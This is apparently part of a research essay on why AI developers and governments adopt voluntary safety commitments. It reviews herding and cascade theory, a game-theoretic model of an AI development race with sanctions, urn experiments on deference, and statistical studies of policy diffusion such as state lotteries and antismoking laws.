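*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) argues that managers may copy one another's investments and ignore substantial private information because they worry about their reputations in the labour market. The lecture slides *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) explain this as sharing the blame. Able managers all observe part of the same truth, while the others observe unrelated noise. Able managers therefore tend to be wrong together, so a shared mistake damages a reputation less than a solitary one.

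To put invented numbers on this, suppose half of all heads of safety are able. The able ones all reach the same view of a given commitment, which is right 80% of the time, and the others might as well toss coins. The first head of safety has signed. Everyone will later learn whether the commitment was sound, and will assume that each person acted on her own assessment. An observer would then give these probabilities that the second head is able:

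| | Commitment proves sound | Commitment proves unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Second head signed** | 65% | 46% |
| **Second head refused** | 13% | 53% |

The second head starts with a reputation of 50% and loses four points if she is wrong along with the first head, but 37 if she is wrong alone. If her own assessment is unfavourable, it cancels out the first head's, and she thinks the commitment is as likely to be sound as not. On average, signing then leaves her at 56% and refusing at 33%, so she signs. If observers realise that she would have signed whatever her assessment, they learn nothing from her signing and her reputation stays at 50%, which is still better than refusing.

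*Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) shows that managers generally herd for reputation even when their errors are independent. Suppose the heads of two companies have the same abilities as before but make independent errors, and everyone starts out 60% sure that the commitment is sound. The first head signs, which reveals a favourable signal. The second has an unfavourable signal, which offsets the first, so she is back at 60% and signing gives her the best chance of looking right. But if her company would gain 1 from a sound commitment and lose 2 from an unsound one, it can expect to lose 0.2 if she signs, so it would want her to refuse.

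Who follows whom may help distinguish reputational herding from cascades. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that experts are more likely to herd for reputation when their information overlaps. Someone who wants to learn has less reason to copy an expert who knows the same things. This prediction matters here because AI safety staff read much of the same research. The paper also predicts that people with high reputations herd less, because they trust their own signals more and can survive a bad outcome. It compares award-winning stock analysts with runners-up of similar ability and finds results broadly consistent with the theory, but notes that earlier research predicted a different effect of reputation.

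### Waiting for someone else to go first

Developers can often choose when to decide, and may deliberately wait to see what others know. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) analyses this kind of waiting. Adopters in its model learn from one another, but one adopter's choice doesn't change another's payoff.

Suppose two developers assess a commitment that is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and each assessment is right 70% of the time. A developer gains 0.4 from signing a sound commitment and loses 0.6 from signing an unsound one. Only a developer with a favourable assessment considers signing, and it expects to gain 0.1. It would expect to gain 0.24 if it knew that the other's assessment was also favourable, and to lose 0.1 if it knew that the other's was unfavourable. Each would prefer the other to move first, though signing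 a year later is worth 10% less.

The two developers can't both be certain to wait, since neither would then learn anything from waiting. In the symmetric equilibrium, a developer with a favourable assessment signs at once with a probability of 78%, which makes signing and waiting equally attractive. If neither signs in the first year, each treats the other's not signing as evidence against the commitment and never signs. When both assessments are favourable, neither developer signs about 5% of the time, even though the two assessments together make it 84% likely that the commitment is sound.

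Chamley and Gale predict that when there are many potential adopters, hardly any will move for a period, and then adoption will either surge or collapse. The delay cancels out the benefit of watching others, so adopters do no better on average than if they couldn't see one another. Very patient adopters almost never take up a bad project, but they may all fail to take up a good one. A commitment could therefore have few signatories even if many potential adopters have assessed it favourably.

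A surge of commitments is hard to interpret. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Zhang in which the best-informed party has the least to gain by waiting. Everyone else waits for it to act and then follows immediately. A dozen commitments in a month might therefore reflect a single party's assessment, or they might all be responses to a common shock such as a summit deadline.

### Pressure and emulation

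Governments, customers and investors can get others to sign a commitment without persuading them that its text is sound. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) mentions several bodies that can enforce voluntary standards indirectly, including insurers, research funders and government programmes against deceptive business practices. If a government asked its suppliers to sign when their contracts came up for renewal, they would adopt the commitment in the order of their renewal dates, even if none of them knew that the others had signed.

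Pressure to make a pledge can also grow as more companies sign it. A customer will struggle to insist on a pledge that no supplier has made, but can easily insist once nine out of ten have made it. The first nine signatures then help cause the tenth through customer demand, whatever the tenth supplier thinks of the other nine companies' judgement.

Emulation means copying an admired peer to resemble it. *Threshold models of social influence* (2009) distinguishes joining collective action out of a wish to affiliate with a cause from joining because others' participation suggests the cause is likely to succeed. Only the second motive treats other people's choices as evidence. Suppose a small developer signed a commitment because a laboratory had, then learned that the laboratory hadn't read the text. The developer should reconsider if it had deferred to the laboratory's judgement, but would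 have little reason to if it had signed to belong to the same group.

### Voluntary pledges in a simulated race

Han and colleagues include several of these incentives in a model of an AI race, in which two developers compete for a large prize over many rounds. A safe developer takes precautions, which lower its payoff, and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one skips them and moves at speed $s > 1$. If both finish together, they share the prize. A developer that has been unsafe throughout loses everything with probability $p_r$.

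When the prize is much larger than all other income, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if $p_r > 1 - 1/s$. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one wins outright, so unsafe behaviour can spread even when both would be better off safe. Safe behaviour prevails without help only if $p_r > 1 - 1/(3s)$. At the speed used in the main simulations, $s = 1.5$, these thresholds are 33% and 78%, and the range between them is the dilemma zone.

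Both versions of the two-developer game occur inside that zone. With the paper's payoffs and a 60% risk, a developer facing a safe rival earns about 61 per round by being unsafe and 51 by being safe, so it prefers to free-ride. At a 75% risk, it earns only about 38 by being unsafe, so it prefers to match its safe rival, as in the payoff table above.

The model then lets the developers make a commitment to each other, which binds them only if both agree. There are five strategies:

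- Agree to commit, act safely if the other developer also agrees and unsafely if it doesn't, and never punish.
- Agree on the same terms, and punish a partner that cheats.
- Agree, then cheat.
- Refuse, and act unsafely in the open.
- Refuse, and act safely anyway.

In a model population of 100 developers, each compares its earnings with another's and is more likely to copy the other's strategy the more the other has earned. When the risk is below 33%, developers that openly refuse to commit and develop unsafely dominate. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, developers that commit and punish cheats take over. At higher risks, most developers act safely without committing, so commitment spreads only in the middle range. A short list of adopters could mean either that developers see little danger or that they see so much that they take precautions without a pledge.

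Whether commitment holds up in that range depends on the sanction. Punishment cuts a cheat's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the other developer by 0.3, it continues at 0.7 and stays ahead. If punishing slows it by 1, it stops while the cheat keeps moving, and cheats gain a foothold in the population. An outside institution can impose the sanction instead, with similar results. But when the sanction cuts the cheat's speed by only 0.5, the cheat still moves as fast as a safe developer, and the commitment does less to reduce unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues call sanctions essential, which suggests that a pledge nobody enforces may not hold up.

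They favour voluntary commitments because punishing every unsafe developer also suppresses risk-taking when risks are low, which is beneficial in the model. But the model includes only the developers' own gains and losses. An unsafe developer loses its winnings in a disaster and nobody else is harmed, which is a large omission in a model of AI safety.

The model also assumes that developers imitate one another, which researchers studying diffusion would want to detect. Its developers see one another's earnings and copy the more profitable strategies, so they already respond to outcomes. They have no private signals about whether a safety text is sound, and punishers always catch cheats. Commitments are agreements between two parties, so there is no growing public list for a third to read. Han and colleagues expect the same qualitative results with more players, but in the race model they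 build on, the zone where safe development prevails without help disappears as the number of players rises. Their own model also assumes that every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that the conflict between private and collective interest shrinks considerably when some developers have many more connections than others.

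### What each mechanism predicts

Dates alone can't show which of these mechanisms is at work, but the mechanisms imply different reactions when a company leaves a pledge. Under payoff interdependence, its direct competitors should reconsider first. Under deference, anyone who relied on its judgement should reconsider, including a government that doesn't compete with it.

A company's size may predict adoption even in a cascade, since small companies have more reason to copy. The useful characteristics are those that affect whether the commitment suits the company, such as how dangerous its own models are.

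The predictions below are tendencies. Those for pressure and emulation follow from the definitions alone and are the least secure.

| Mechanism | Do the adopter's own characteristics still predict adoption? | Do earlier adopters' outcomes matter? | Does a rival's exit trigger exit? | Does new evidence about the commitment trigger a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment | Yes, especially its own risks and costs | Only as public facts about the commitment | No | Yes, if it is strong enough to change the adopter's own assessment |
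| Deference, including cascades | Weakly; in a cascade its private assessment has no effect | Yes, good or bad results can end a cascade | Yes, if others read the exit as a judgement on the text | Yes, and in a cascade modest evidence may be enough |
| Payoff interdependence | Yes, especially exposure to particular rivals | Only if they change the expected costs or gains | Yes, mainly among direct competitors | Only if it changes the payoffs enough |
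| Reputational herding | The decision-maker's standing predicts more than the company's risks | Less than under deference, because a shared failure costs little | Rarely after one exit; more likely after several | Yes if it is public, because leaving then looks defensible |
| Strategic delay | Yes, the best-informed and least patient move first | Yes, if they become visible before the adopter decides | Yes, if others read the exit as bad news | Yes, it can end the waiting with a surge or a collapse |
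| Pressure | Yes, mainly dependence on whoever applies it | Little | No, unless the exit shows that the pressure has eased | Only if it changes what that party demands |
| Emulation | Yes, mainly ties to the admired peer | Little, unless they damage the peer's standing | Yes if the admired peer leaves, otherwise no | Little |

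## Laboratory and survey experiments on following others

These mechanisms are much easier to tell apart if you know what each adopter privately believed. An experimenter knows this because she gives participants their private signals. She can count how often participants go against their own signal after watching earlier participants choose differently. She can also set the payoffs so that nobody gains or loses by another person's choice, and leave out rivals, reputations and deadlines. Any following that remains comes mostly from what people infer from one another's choices, apart from mistakes and a simple preference for doing what others do.

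*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) set the pattern for this research. The experimenter secretly picks one of two urns. In the usual version, urn A holds two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and urn B holds one "a" and two "b"s. Each participant in turn privately sees one ball from the chosen urn, learns the earlier guesses, announces a guess about which urn was chosen, and earns money if it is right. The ball is therefore a private signal that is right two times in three, and the game closely matches the 1992 cascade model.

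Once the early guesses agree, later participants do best to follow them, whichever ball they have seen themselves. Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most of the periods in which the early guesses made following the best choice. Çelen and Kariv added a version with continuous signals, in which some participants have much stronger private evidence than others but all must choose between the same few actions.

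So people do override their own information. Economists have disagreed about how readily they do it.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this kind, containing roughly 30,000 guesses. For each combination of earlier guesses and the participant's own ball, he estimated from the data how often going against the ball would have been right. This accounts for the mistakes earlier participants actually made, which the theory leaves out. When following others was the better choice, participants earned 53% of the possible payoffs, only slightly more than they would have by choosing at random. The average participant went against her own ball only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, whereas someone who weighed the evidence correctly would do so at anything better than even odds.

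On these figures, people defer far too little. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, object to how he worked out which choice was better. His estimates depend partly on how earlier participants behaved and partly on how often the balls happened to be right in that experiment. An analyst has to estimate the first, but the second is luck and doesn't need to be estimated, because everyone knew what the urns contained. In four of the treatments, luck distorted the estimates so much that a participant who went first, with only one ball to go on, would seem to have done better by betting against it.

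The error makes people look more stubborn than they are. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues simulated players who judged the evidence correctly but often made mistakes when choosing. These players appeared, by Weizsäcker's method, to want odds of nearly 2 to 1 before contradicting their own signals.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then repeated the analysis using the true contents of the urns. Their data covered 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants, and about 95% of it matched Weizsäcker's. The odds people required before following others fell from about 2.1 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1. When following others was the better choice, participants did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. In those cases they earned 87% of what the best choice would have earned, close to the 93% they earned when they should have trusted their own ball.

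The 87% overstates how well participants chose, and it isn't directly comparable with Weizsäcker's 53%. If following others wins 65% of the time, tossing a coin wins 50% of the time and so collects 77% of the best available earnings. The share of correct choices is a better measure. It was 60%, well below the 92% participants achieved when their own ball was the better bet.

After the correction, people still need more than even odds to go against their own information, and the data still reject the hypothesis that they judge others' choices correctly. But the size of the bias is uncertain. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues mention a single experiment by the same three economists, with almost 20,000 observations, in which the bias towards one's own information almost disappeared.

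A reluctance of this size delays a cascade but doesn't prevent it. In the earlier example, where private signals are right 70% of the time, suppose a developer needs odds of 1.6 to 1 to contradict its own assessment. It will follow that assessment after one signature, when the odds are even, but contradict it after two, when they are 2.3 to 1. Sixteen signatures are then evidence of two favourable assessments, the same number as when developers with balanced evidence follow their own signals.

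### Long runs and well-informed latecomers

Under the 1992 theory, someone with better information should easily break a cascade. *Fragility of Information Cascades* (Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, 2008) tested this with 96 students in Strasbourg. In each round, nine participants took turns guessing which of two urns was in use, each with a ball that matched the correct urn two times in three. Seven others watched those guesses and then made their own, with balls that matched four times in five. Urn A had a 55% chance of being the one in use, which prevented ties between the two urns.

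In theory, a run of matching guesses never reveals more than two of the weaker signals, so participants with the stronger signal should always trust it. Koessler and colleagues looked at what participants did when their ball contradicted an established run:

| Lead of the majority | Weaker signal: joined the majority | Stronger signal: joined the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 guess | 24% | – |
| 2 guesses | 64% | 35% |
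| 3 guesses | 76% | 50% |
| 4 or more | 87% | 84% |

Once the lead reached four, better information made almost no difference. Overall, the better-informed participants broke only about a third of the cascades they should have broken.

In half of the sessions, participants also reported how likely they thought each urn was, and earned more for accurate reports. According to the theory, one guess of A justifies 71% confidence in urn A, and three more guesses of A shouldn't change that. If every guess had reflected the guesser's own ball, four in a row would justify 95%. Participants' confidence kept rising as the run grew, and stayed close to the level that would be justified if every guess had reflected the guesser's own ball. They seem to have counted each guess as separate evidence, much as someone might count sixteen signatures as sixteen assessments, and this helps explain the table.

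Better-informed participants who followed the majority made less of a mistake than the theory suggests. Only 24% of participants followed a lead of one when their own ball pointed the other way, so many guesses reflected the guesser's ball, and the later ones carried some information. A rough calculation from the rates at which people followed gives close to even odds to a participant with a strong signal against a lead of four, so joining the majority did little to lower their chance of guessing correctly. The experiment shows that cascades are harder to break than the theory predicts, but it is weaker evidence that the people who didn't break them were foolish.

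In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) gave some participants signals that were right six times in seven. They collected enough data to estimate how informative each run of guesses was. No run was more informative than two ordinary signals, so participants with the strong signal always did best by trusting it. On average, they nevertheless followed the majority once it led by four guesses, and they lost so much that they would have done better without seeing anyone else's guesses.

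People with weak signals made the opposite mistake and relied on them too much. When a single earlier guess contradicted a weak signal, participants followed the guess only slightly more often than the signal, although the incentive to follow the guess was 1.75 times as strong. March and Ziegelmeyer divided the participants who had watched others into three nearly equal groups: those who learned well from others, those who followed too much, and those who followed too little.

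This result suggests that deference may not be most common among small companies and governments without technical staff, even though they have the most to gain from copying. If they behave like these participants, they will copy less than they should, while a large laboratory with good test results of its own may sign because many others have, when it would otherwise have refused. Later adopters would then miss a refusal from which they could have learned a lot.

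Three further experiments by March and Ziegelmeyer distinguish between possible causes of excessive following. In one, participants saw earlier participants' signals directly instead of their guesses. They still went against their own strong signal too often, even when the incentive to follow it was 1.4 times the incentive to abandon it. Part of the problem is therefore how people combine evidence, regardless of how well they understand others' behavior. In another experiment, participants knew that the earlier guesses came from computers that chose rationally. Excessive following was somewhat worse than with human predecessors, apparently because participants were less sure how other people chose.

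The share of participants who generally followed too much was 14% when they saw signals, 34% when they saw other people's guesses and 44% when they saw the computers' guesses. If developers behave similarly, publishing test results alongside a safety policy should reduce but not end unthinking agreement. A reputation for expert judgement could increase it, because participants copied the computers' guesses most.

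### When copying helps

Imitation can also improve decisions when nobody has private information. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, compared two groups of participants who made repeated choices. Both groups could consult the same public data, but one could also see others' earlier choices. Those choices added no information about payoffs beyond what was in the data, but the group that could see them made the best choice more often.

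A likely reason is that data are hard to interpret, so a choice many people made after seeing the same data is a useful check on one's own interpretation. Much of the research on AI risk is public, so a developer that follows others who have read the same papers may be correcting its own misreading, even if it learns no new facts. The participants chose repeatedly, though, so a group that had settled on a poor option could move away from it.

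Copying too little can also leave a group worse informed. In Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, participants received a private signal and then guessed repeatedly while watching only their neighbours in a network. They gave too little weight to better-informed neighbours. Some networks couldn't have pooled everyone's information even if all the participants had behaved perfectly. A small developer that watches only its closest competitors might likewise miss what it could learn from a better-informed company's choice.

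### Officials reading about other cities

Governments' choices are harder to interpret than those of students guessing about urns, because politics also influences them. *How do public officials learn about policy*, an article on a field experiment, points out that governments run by the same party often serve voters with similar demands, so they may try similar policies at the same time without having learned from one another. An experimenter can get round this by choosing at random what each official reads.

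Butler, Volden and colleagues (2017), in *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, put two experiments into national surveys of US municipal officials. The officials read short descriptions of other cities' policies on zoning or home foreclosures and could ask to learn more. Those whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less willing to learn about it, but stressing its success or its adoption elsewhere by members of their own party could overcome this reluctance. Even officials who would normally favour such a policy were less interested in learning from the opposing party.

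Both a policy's success and the identity of its adopters therefore affect officials' interest. Responding to success requires knowing how the policy turned out, which a list of signatories can't show. An official who responds to the adopters' party may reasonably think that people who share her aims have already checked whether the policy serves those aims, which would be deference. She may also just want to do what her own side does, which is emulation. Because the experimenters didn't give officials private signals, they can't tell how much of the response to party was deference and how much was emulation.

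Butler and colleagues also measured a very early step, asking for more information, which takes an official a few minutes and commits her city to nothing. In a sense, this is the opposite of joining a cascade, because an official who reads about a policy acquires a private signal of her own. Their results show which earlier adopters officials are willing to learn about. For AI commitments, this suggests that who has signed may matter more than how many have. A government that distrusts regulation might ignore twenty signatures from governments it thinks favor regulation and look closely at one from a government like itself.

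### From the urn to the boardroom

One reason to doubt the urn experiments is that many of them used students. Alevy, Haigh and List (2007), in *Information Cascades*, ran a cascade experiment with financial market professionals, who have more practice than students at reading other people's decisions. But the urn task is still much simpler than deciding on a safety commitment, because it has one right answer, a known payoff and signals of known quality. A developer has to guess how good its own assessment and everyone else's were.

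Companies and governments also decide in groups, and cascades can happen within a group. If directors speak in turn, the later ones may follow the first two regardless of their private views. Outsiders may then take the company's decision for the considered view of the whole board, even though only the first two speakers influenced it. A secret ballot would help, as sealed envelopes would at a summit, because each participant would choose without seeing the others' choices.

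How a group rewards its members also matters. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, extended the urn game to decisions by majority rule and to a setting that rewarded participants for agreeing with one another. They based the second version on proceedings in which people have an incentive to write reports that match those of others, and they observed substantial cascades in it. A safety team whose managers dislike surprises has much the same incentive, as does a ministry whose officials have to clear a text with colleagues abroad.

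Lawyers change what a board is deciding, because they will ask whether a promise is enforceable, whether a vaguer verb would do and whether a competitor has accepted the same clause. A company could copy an earlier adopter's wording because its lawyers consider it legally safe, while relying entirely on its own staff to judge the danger of its models. The urn game doesn't allow for this kind of partial copying, because the only thing a participant can copy is another person's guess.

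Participants in the standard urn game also don't compete with each other. Each earns the same amount for a correct guess whatever the others do, so these experiments can't show how often developers follow one another because committing puts them at less of a disadvantage once rivals have committed. If developers followed each other more often than participants did, competition could explain the difference, even if developers didn't defer to others' judgment any more than participants did.

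Participants also get feedback that adopters rarely have. The students in Strasbourg played fifteen rounds in the same group and learned after each one which urn was used, so they could find out how far to trust a long run of guesses. A developer may sign only a few major commitments in a decade, and if no disaster follows, it won't know whether the commitment prevented one.

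## Statistical studies of earlier policies and industry codes

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't see an adopter's private signal. They try to infer what drove each government or company to adopt a policy from the date of adoption and from facts about the adopter, such as its wealth, politics and neighbours. If a government judged a policy for itself, its own circumstances should help predict when it adopted the policy. If it followed others, their earlier adoptions should also help predict the date.

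### Adoption one year at a time

Before 1990, political scientists usually tested the influence of a state's own characteristics separately from that of its neighbours. Some compared states' characteristics with the order in which they adopted a policy, which could mean explaining a recent adoption by what a state had been like decades earlier. Others checked whether states adopted a policy more often once a neighbour had, but this couldn't distinguish copying from two similar states reaching the same decision at about the same time.

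Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, put both influences into one equation using event history analysis, a method other fields had used to study deaths, bankruptcies and job changes. The method models the adoption hazard, the probability that a state without the policy adopts it in a given year. The data contain one row per state for each year in which it could still adopt, coded 1 if it adopted that year and 0 if it did not. A state leaves the data after adopting, and the states remaining in a given year are called the "risk set". States that never adopt have a 0 in every row, so the analysis uses information about inaction as well as adoption, which a list of signatories does not provide.

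Their data covered the 48 contiguous US states from 1964, when New Hampshire started the first modern state lottery, to 1986, by which time 27 states had one. That gave about 900 rows, of which only 3% were adoptions. In simplified form, the hazard for state $i$ in year $t$ is

$$h_{it}=\Phi(\beta_0+\beta_1x_{it}+\beta_2n_{it}),$$

where $x$ stands for the state's own characteristics and $n$ is the number of bordering states that already have a lottery. The function $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the answer between 0 and 1.

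Richer states were more likely to adopt, as were states with fewer religious fundamentalists, and adoptions were most likely in years with an election for governor. Budget trouble also seemed to encourage adoption, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Neighbours mattered even after the equation had allowed for all of these. For a state that was average in other respects, the estimated chance of adopting within the year was:

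| Neighbours with a lottery | Year after an election | Election year | Election year, poor state budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 11.0% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 6.5% | 23.4% | 30.0% |

Berry and Berry conclude that neighbours have more influence when a state's own circumstances already favour adoption. This is true in percentage points, but their equation has no term for an interaction between the two influences, and its S-shaped curve makes any influence look larger in a state that is already fairly likely to adopt. The proportional effect is larger when circumstances are less favourable. Having four neighbours that have already adopted raises a state's chance of adopting about eightfold in an election year and more than tenfold in the year after one.

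It is also unclear how neighbouring states influenced adoption. Officials may have learned from a neighbouring state's lottery, or voters may have seen it and wanted their own. Residents near the border could also drive across to buy tickets, which took money out of the state. A legislature responding to that loss was reacting to payoff interdependence, and needn't have learned anything about whether lotteries are a good idea. Berry and Berry describe all three possibilities, but counting the neighbours with lotteries can't distinguish between them.

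### Results that change as more states adopt

Berry and Berry analysed state lotteries while states were still adopting them. By 2013, 44 states had one. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, tested how much the timing of such a study matters. They took 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted, analysed each as if the study had ended early, and then added one year of adoptions at a time.

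The lottery result held up well. The influence of neighbours was not statistically significant in the first run, which ended in 1973, but it was significant from the second run onwards, up to 2013, although the estimated effect shrank steadily after 1988. Other results held up less well. For laws that increased the penalties for shoplifting, neighbours seemed to matter in the second run, but the evidence disappeared as more states adopted the laws. For laws that protect victims of sex crimes during trials, the influence of neighbours was at first insignificant, then significant, then insignificant again, and finally significant once 48 states had adopted the laws.

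Only 22 of the 83 policies showed a significant neighbour effect at any point. That count is probably too high, because each policy was tested several times and could have passed by chance. Mallinson and Jansa used the same general set of characteristics for every policy, so some of the instability in the estimates may come from omitting factors that mattered for a particular law. Still, estimates tended to be unstable when there were fewer than about 20 adoptions, so similar estimates for the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul could be unstable too.

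The reasons for adopting a policy may change as it spreads, so adding data won't always settle the matter. In that case, an early study describes the first adopters accurately but later ones badly. Mallinson and Jansa give the example of medical marijuana laws. An early analysis suggested that these laws spread between states with similar ideologies, but the pattern disappeared when the same researchers repeated the analysis with later adoptions.

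### Four mechanisms in one equation

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, examined why governments follow one another, as well as whether they do. They studied policy adoption from 1975 to 2000 in the 675 US cities with at least 50,000 people, covering three kinds of antismoking law: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and restrictions on young people's access to tobacco. They used a separate measure for each of four mechanisms and estimated its effect on the odds that a city would adopt a law in a given year. The percentages in the last column were calculated from their coefficients.

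| Mechanism | Measure | Effect on the odds when tested alone | Effect with all four included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population already covered by local laws | Up 49% for each 10 percentage points | Up 38% |
| Competition | Nearby population without the law, relative to the city's own | Down 4% for each equal-sized neighbour | Down 3% |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest bigger city has the law | About three times as high | Up 58% |
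| Coercion | Whether the state has its own law | Down 26% | Down 29% |
| Coercion | Whether the state forbids local laws | Down 94% | Down 94% |

"Coercion" here means that a state stopped its cities from acting or made action less useful to them. A summit host does the opposite when it asks companies to sign.

The most useful result is that the estimated effect of imitation fell considerably, because much of what had looked like copying the nearest bigger city was a response to cities across the state. A study that measured only the bigger city would have attributed the whole effect to imitation.

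Shipan and Volden also reasoned that imitation should fade quickly, since a city that merely wants to resemble a leader has no reason to wait for results. They repeated the analysis with imitation, learning and competition measured two years earlier. The coefficient for imitation fell by nearly half, from 0.46 to 0.24, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. This fits their prediction, but the two imitation coefficients each have a standard error of about 0.16, so the drop could easily be noise.

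Large cities responded more than small ones to adoption across the state and less to their nearest bigger neighbour. On the study's estimates, that neighbour's influence disappears at a population of about 1.2 million, and concern about losing business to nearby cities disappears at about 150,000. In March and Ziegelmeyer's urn experiments, poorly informed participants copied too little. Small cities may also have copied too little, even if they copied more than large ones. This can't be ruled out because nobody knows what each city would have chosen by itself.

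The weakest part of the study is probably its measure of learning, which includes nothing about whether the laws worked. Shipan and Volden defend it as a measure of the opportunity to learn. There was something to learn, since later research found that antismoking laws reduced smoking without hurting restaurants, and cities rarely repealed them. But the study would have produced the same figures if councils had deferred to other cities' choices, as in a cascade, by counting how many had adopted laws without asking what happened there. A statewide campaign would also have produced them, even if no city had followed another, because the study adjusts for year-to-year changes nationally but not within a single state.

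The labels are no more reliable elsewhere in the field. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016) compared 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012 and found that researchers had used different indicators for the same mechanism and the same indicator for different mechanisms. Researchers may therefore describe the same evidence as "learning" in one study and "emulation" in another, so what each study measured is a safer guide than the label.

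### Comparing pairs of adopters

An adopter that learns from others should be influenced by how their policies turned out. To test this, researchers need to know which earlier adopter a later one resembles, and they can't get this from a count of neighbours.

Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, compared pairs of states to study changes they made between 1998 and 2001 to the Children's Health Insurance Program, which covers children in low-income families. Each row of his data covers two states in one year and records whether the first changed its policy to be more like the second's. The order matters because Ohio may copy Texas without Texas copying Ohio, so 50 states give 2,450 ordered pairs a year.

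States were more likely to copy successful programmes than failing ones. Success mattered most for changes that lowered costs, and it mattered more when a legislature made the change than when an administrative agency did. States also copied others with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just nearby ones. In a cascade based on choices alone, a failing programme would attract as many followers as a successful one, so these states were doing more than following earlier choices. They could also examine results, which most signatories to a new pledge can't do.

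Comparing pairs of states can make independent decisions look like copying. Suppose 40 of 50 states already have a generous programme and one of the others expands its own for purely local reasons. Its policy is now closer to those of 40 other states, so the data contain 40 apparent cases of copying. Boehmke (2009), in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?*, describes this ambiguity and shows, using state policies on pain management, that a modified model leads to different conclusions. Gilardi and Fueglister (2008), in a guide to the method, add that the pairs are not independent of one another, which is Galton's objection again. One state's decision appears in dozens of rows, so a researcher who treats the rows as separate evidence will be far too confident in the results.

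Governments also choose which results to pay attention to. Gilardi (2010), in *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, studied cuts in unemployment benefits by comparing pairs of countries in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Right-wing governments responded more than others to how such cuts had affected the election results of the governments that made them. A government can thus study an earlier adopter carefully to learn a policy's electoral effects without learning whether the policy is good for the unemployed.

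Some governments seem not to have learned from others' misfortunes. Poulsen and Aisbett (2013), in *When the Claim Hits*, studied developing countries that had signed bilateral investment treaties, which let a foreign investor take the host government to international arbitration. They combined statistics on when countries signed with other evidence on how officials decided. Governments often ignored the risk until an investor brought a claim against them, and only then became more cautious about signing.

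In the basic cascade model, a modest piece of bad news can stop everyone, but governments mostly kept signing treaties despite such news in the form of claims against other countries. Poulsen and Aisbett argue that people tend to ignore unlikely disasters until they have a vivid example of their own. If so, the treaties kept spreading more because governments overlooked the risk than because they reasoned carefully from what others had done. However, a country that has signed with its main partners has fewer left to sign with and is also more exposed to claims, so its signing might have slowed anyway at about the time the first claim against it arrived.

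### What predicts early adoption and what predicts late

Comparing early adopters with late ones is an older test. It is perhaps the most tempting one for safety commitments, because it requires little more than adoption dates and a few facts about each adopter.

Tolbert and Zucker (1983), in *Institutional sources of change in the formal structure of organizations*, studied US cities that adopted civil service reform between 1880 and 1935. The reform replaced political patronage with formal rules for hiring city employees. Where a state required the reform, cities adopted it rapidly, regardless of their characteristics. It spread slowly where cities could choose. Among those cities, city characteristics predicted who adopted early, apparently because the early adopters had administrative problems that the reform might solve, but did not predict who adopted late. Tolbert and Zucker argue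 that by then a properly run city was expected to have the reform.

A city that adopted late might have done so out of deference, believing that so many other cities couldn't be wrong, or to protect its reputation, worrying that it would seem backward. Either motive would weaken the connection between a city's circumstances and its decision.

*Customization or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) used survey and archival data on more than 2,700 US hospitals to examine how they adopted total quality management, a set of techniques for finding and fixing faults in how an organisation works. Early adopters tailored it to their own needs and became more efficient. Later ones tended to take the standard version and gained legitimacy instead. Whether a hospital tailored the practice is better evidence of copying than when it adopted it, because a hospital has to think about its own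 wards before it can adapt a technique to them. However, the standard version may also have improved by the time the later hospitals adopted it, and an organisation that takes a well-tested template unchanged may have judged independently that it can't do better.

### Late because they needed it less

A simpler possible explanation is that the cities with the most to gain from civil service reform adopted it first, and the rest, which had little need of it, adopted it later for minor or accidental reasons. A researcher would then find that cities' circumstances helped predict early adoption but not late adoption, even though no city had copied another.

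An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose every city decides for itself, and a high need for reform always makes a city four times as likely to adopt in a given year. Half the cities in each group also have an enthusiastic mayor, which the researcher doesn't know. High-need cities adopt at a rate of 40% a year with an enthusiastic mayor and 5% without one. The rates for low-need cities are 10% and 1.25%. Among cities that haven't yet adopted, the researcher would see:

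| | Hazard in year 1 | Hazard in year 11 |
|---|---|---|
| High-need cities | 22.5% | 5.3% |
| Low-need cities | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| All remaining cities, if the groups start out equal | 14.1% | 4.3% |

The apparent effect of need falls from a ratio of 4 to a ratio of 1.4, even though need matters exactly as much in each city as it did at the start. By year 11, nearly all the high-need cities with enthusiastic mayors have left the sample, so the researcher is comparing mostly reluctant high-need cities with a more mixed group of low-need ones. Event history analysis doesn't remove this problem, because it can adjust only for measured characteristics.

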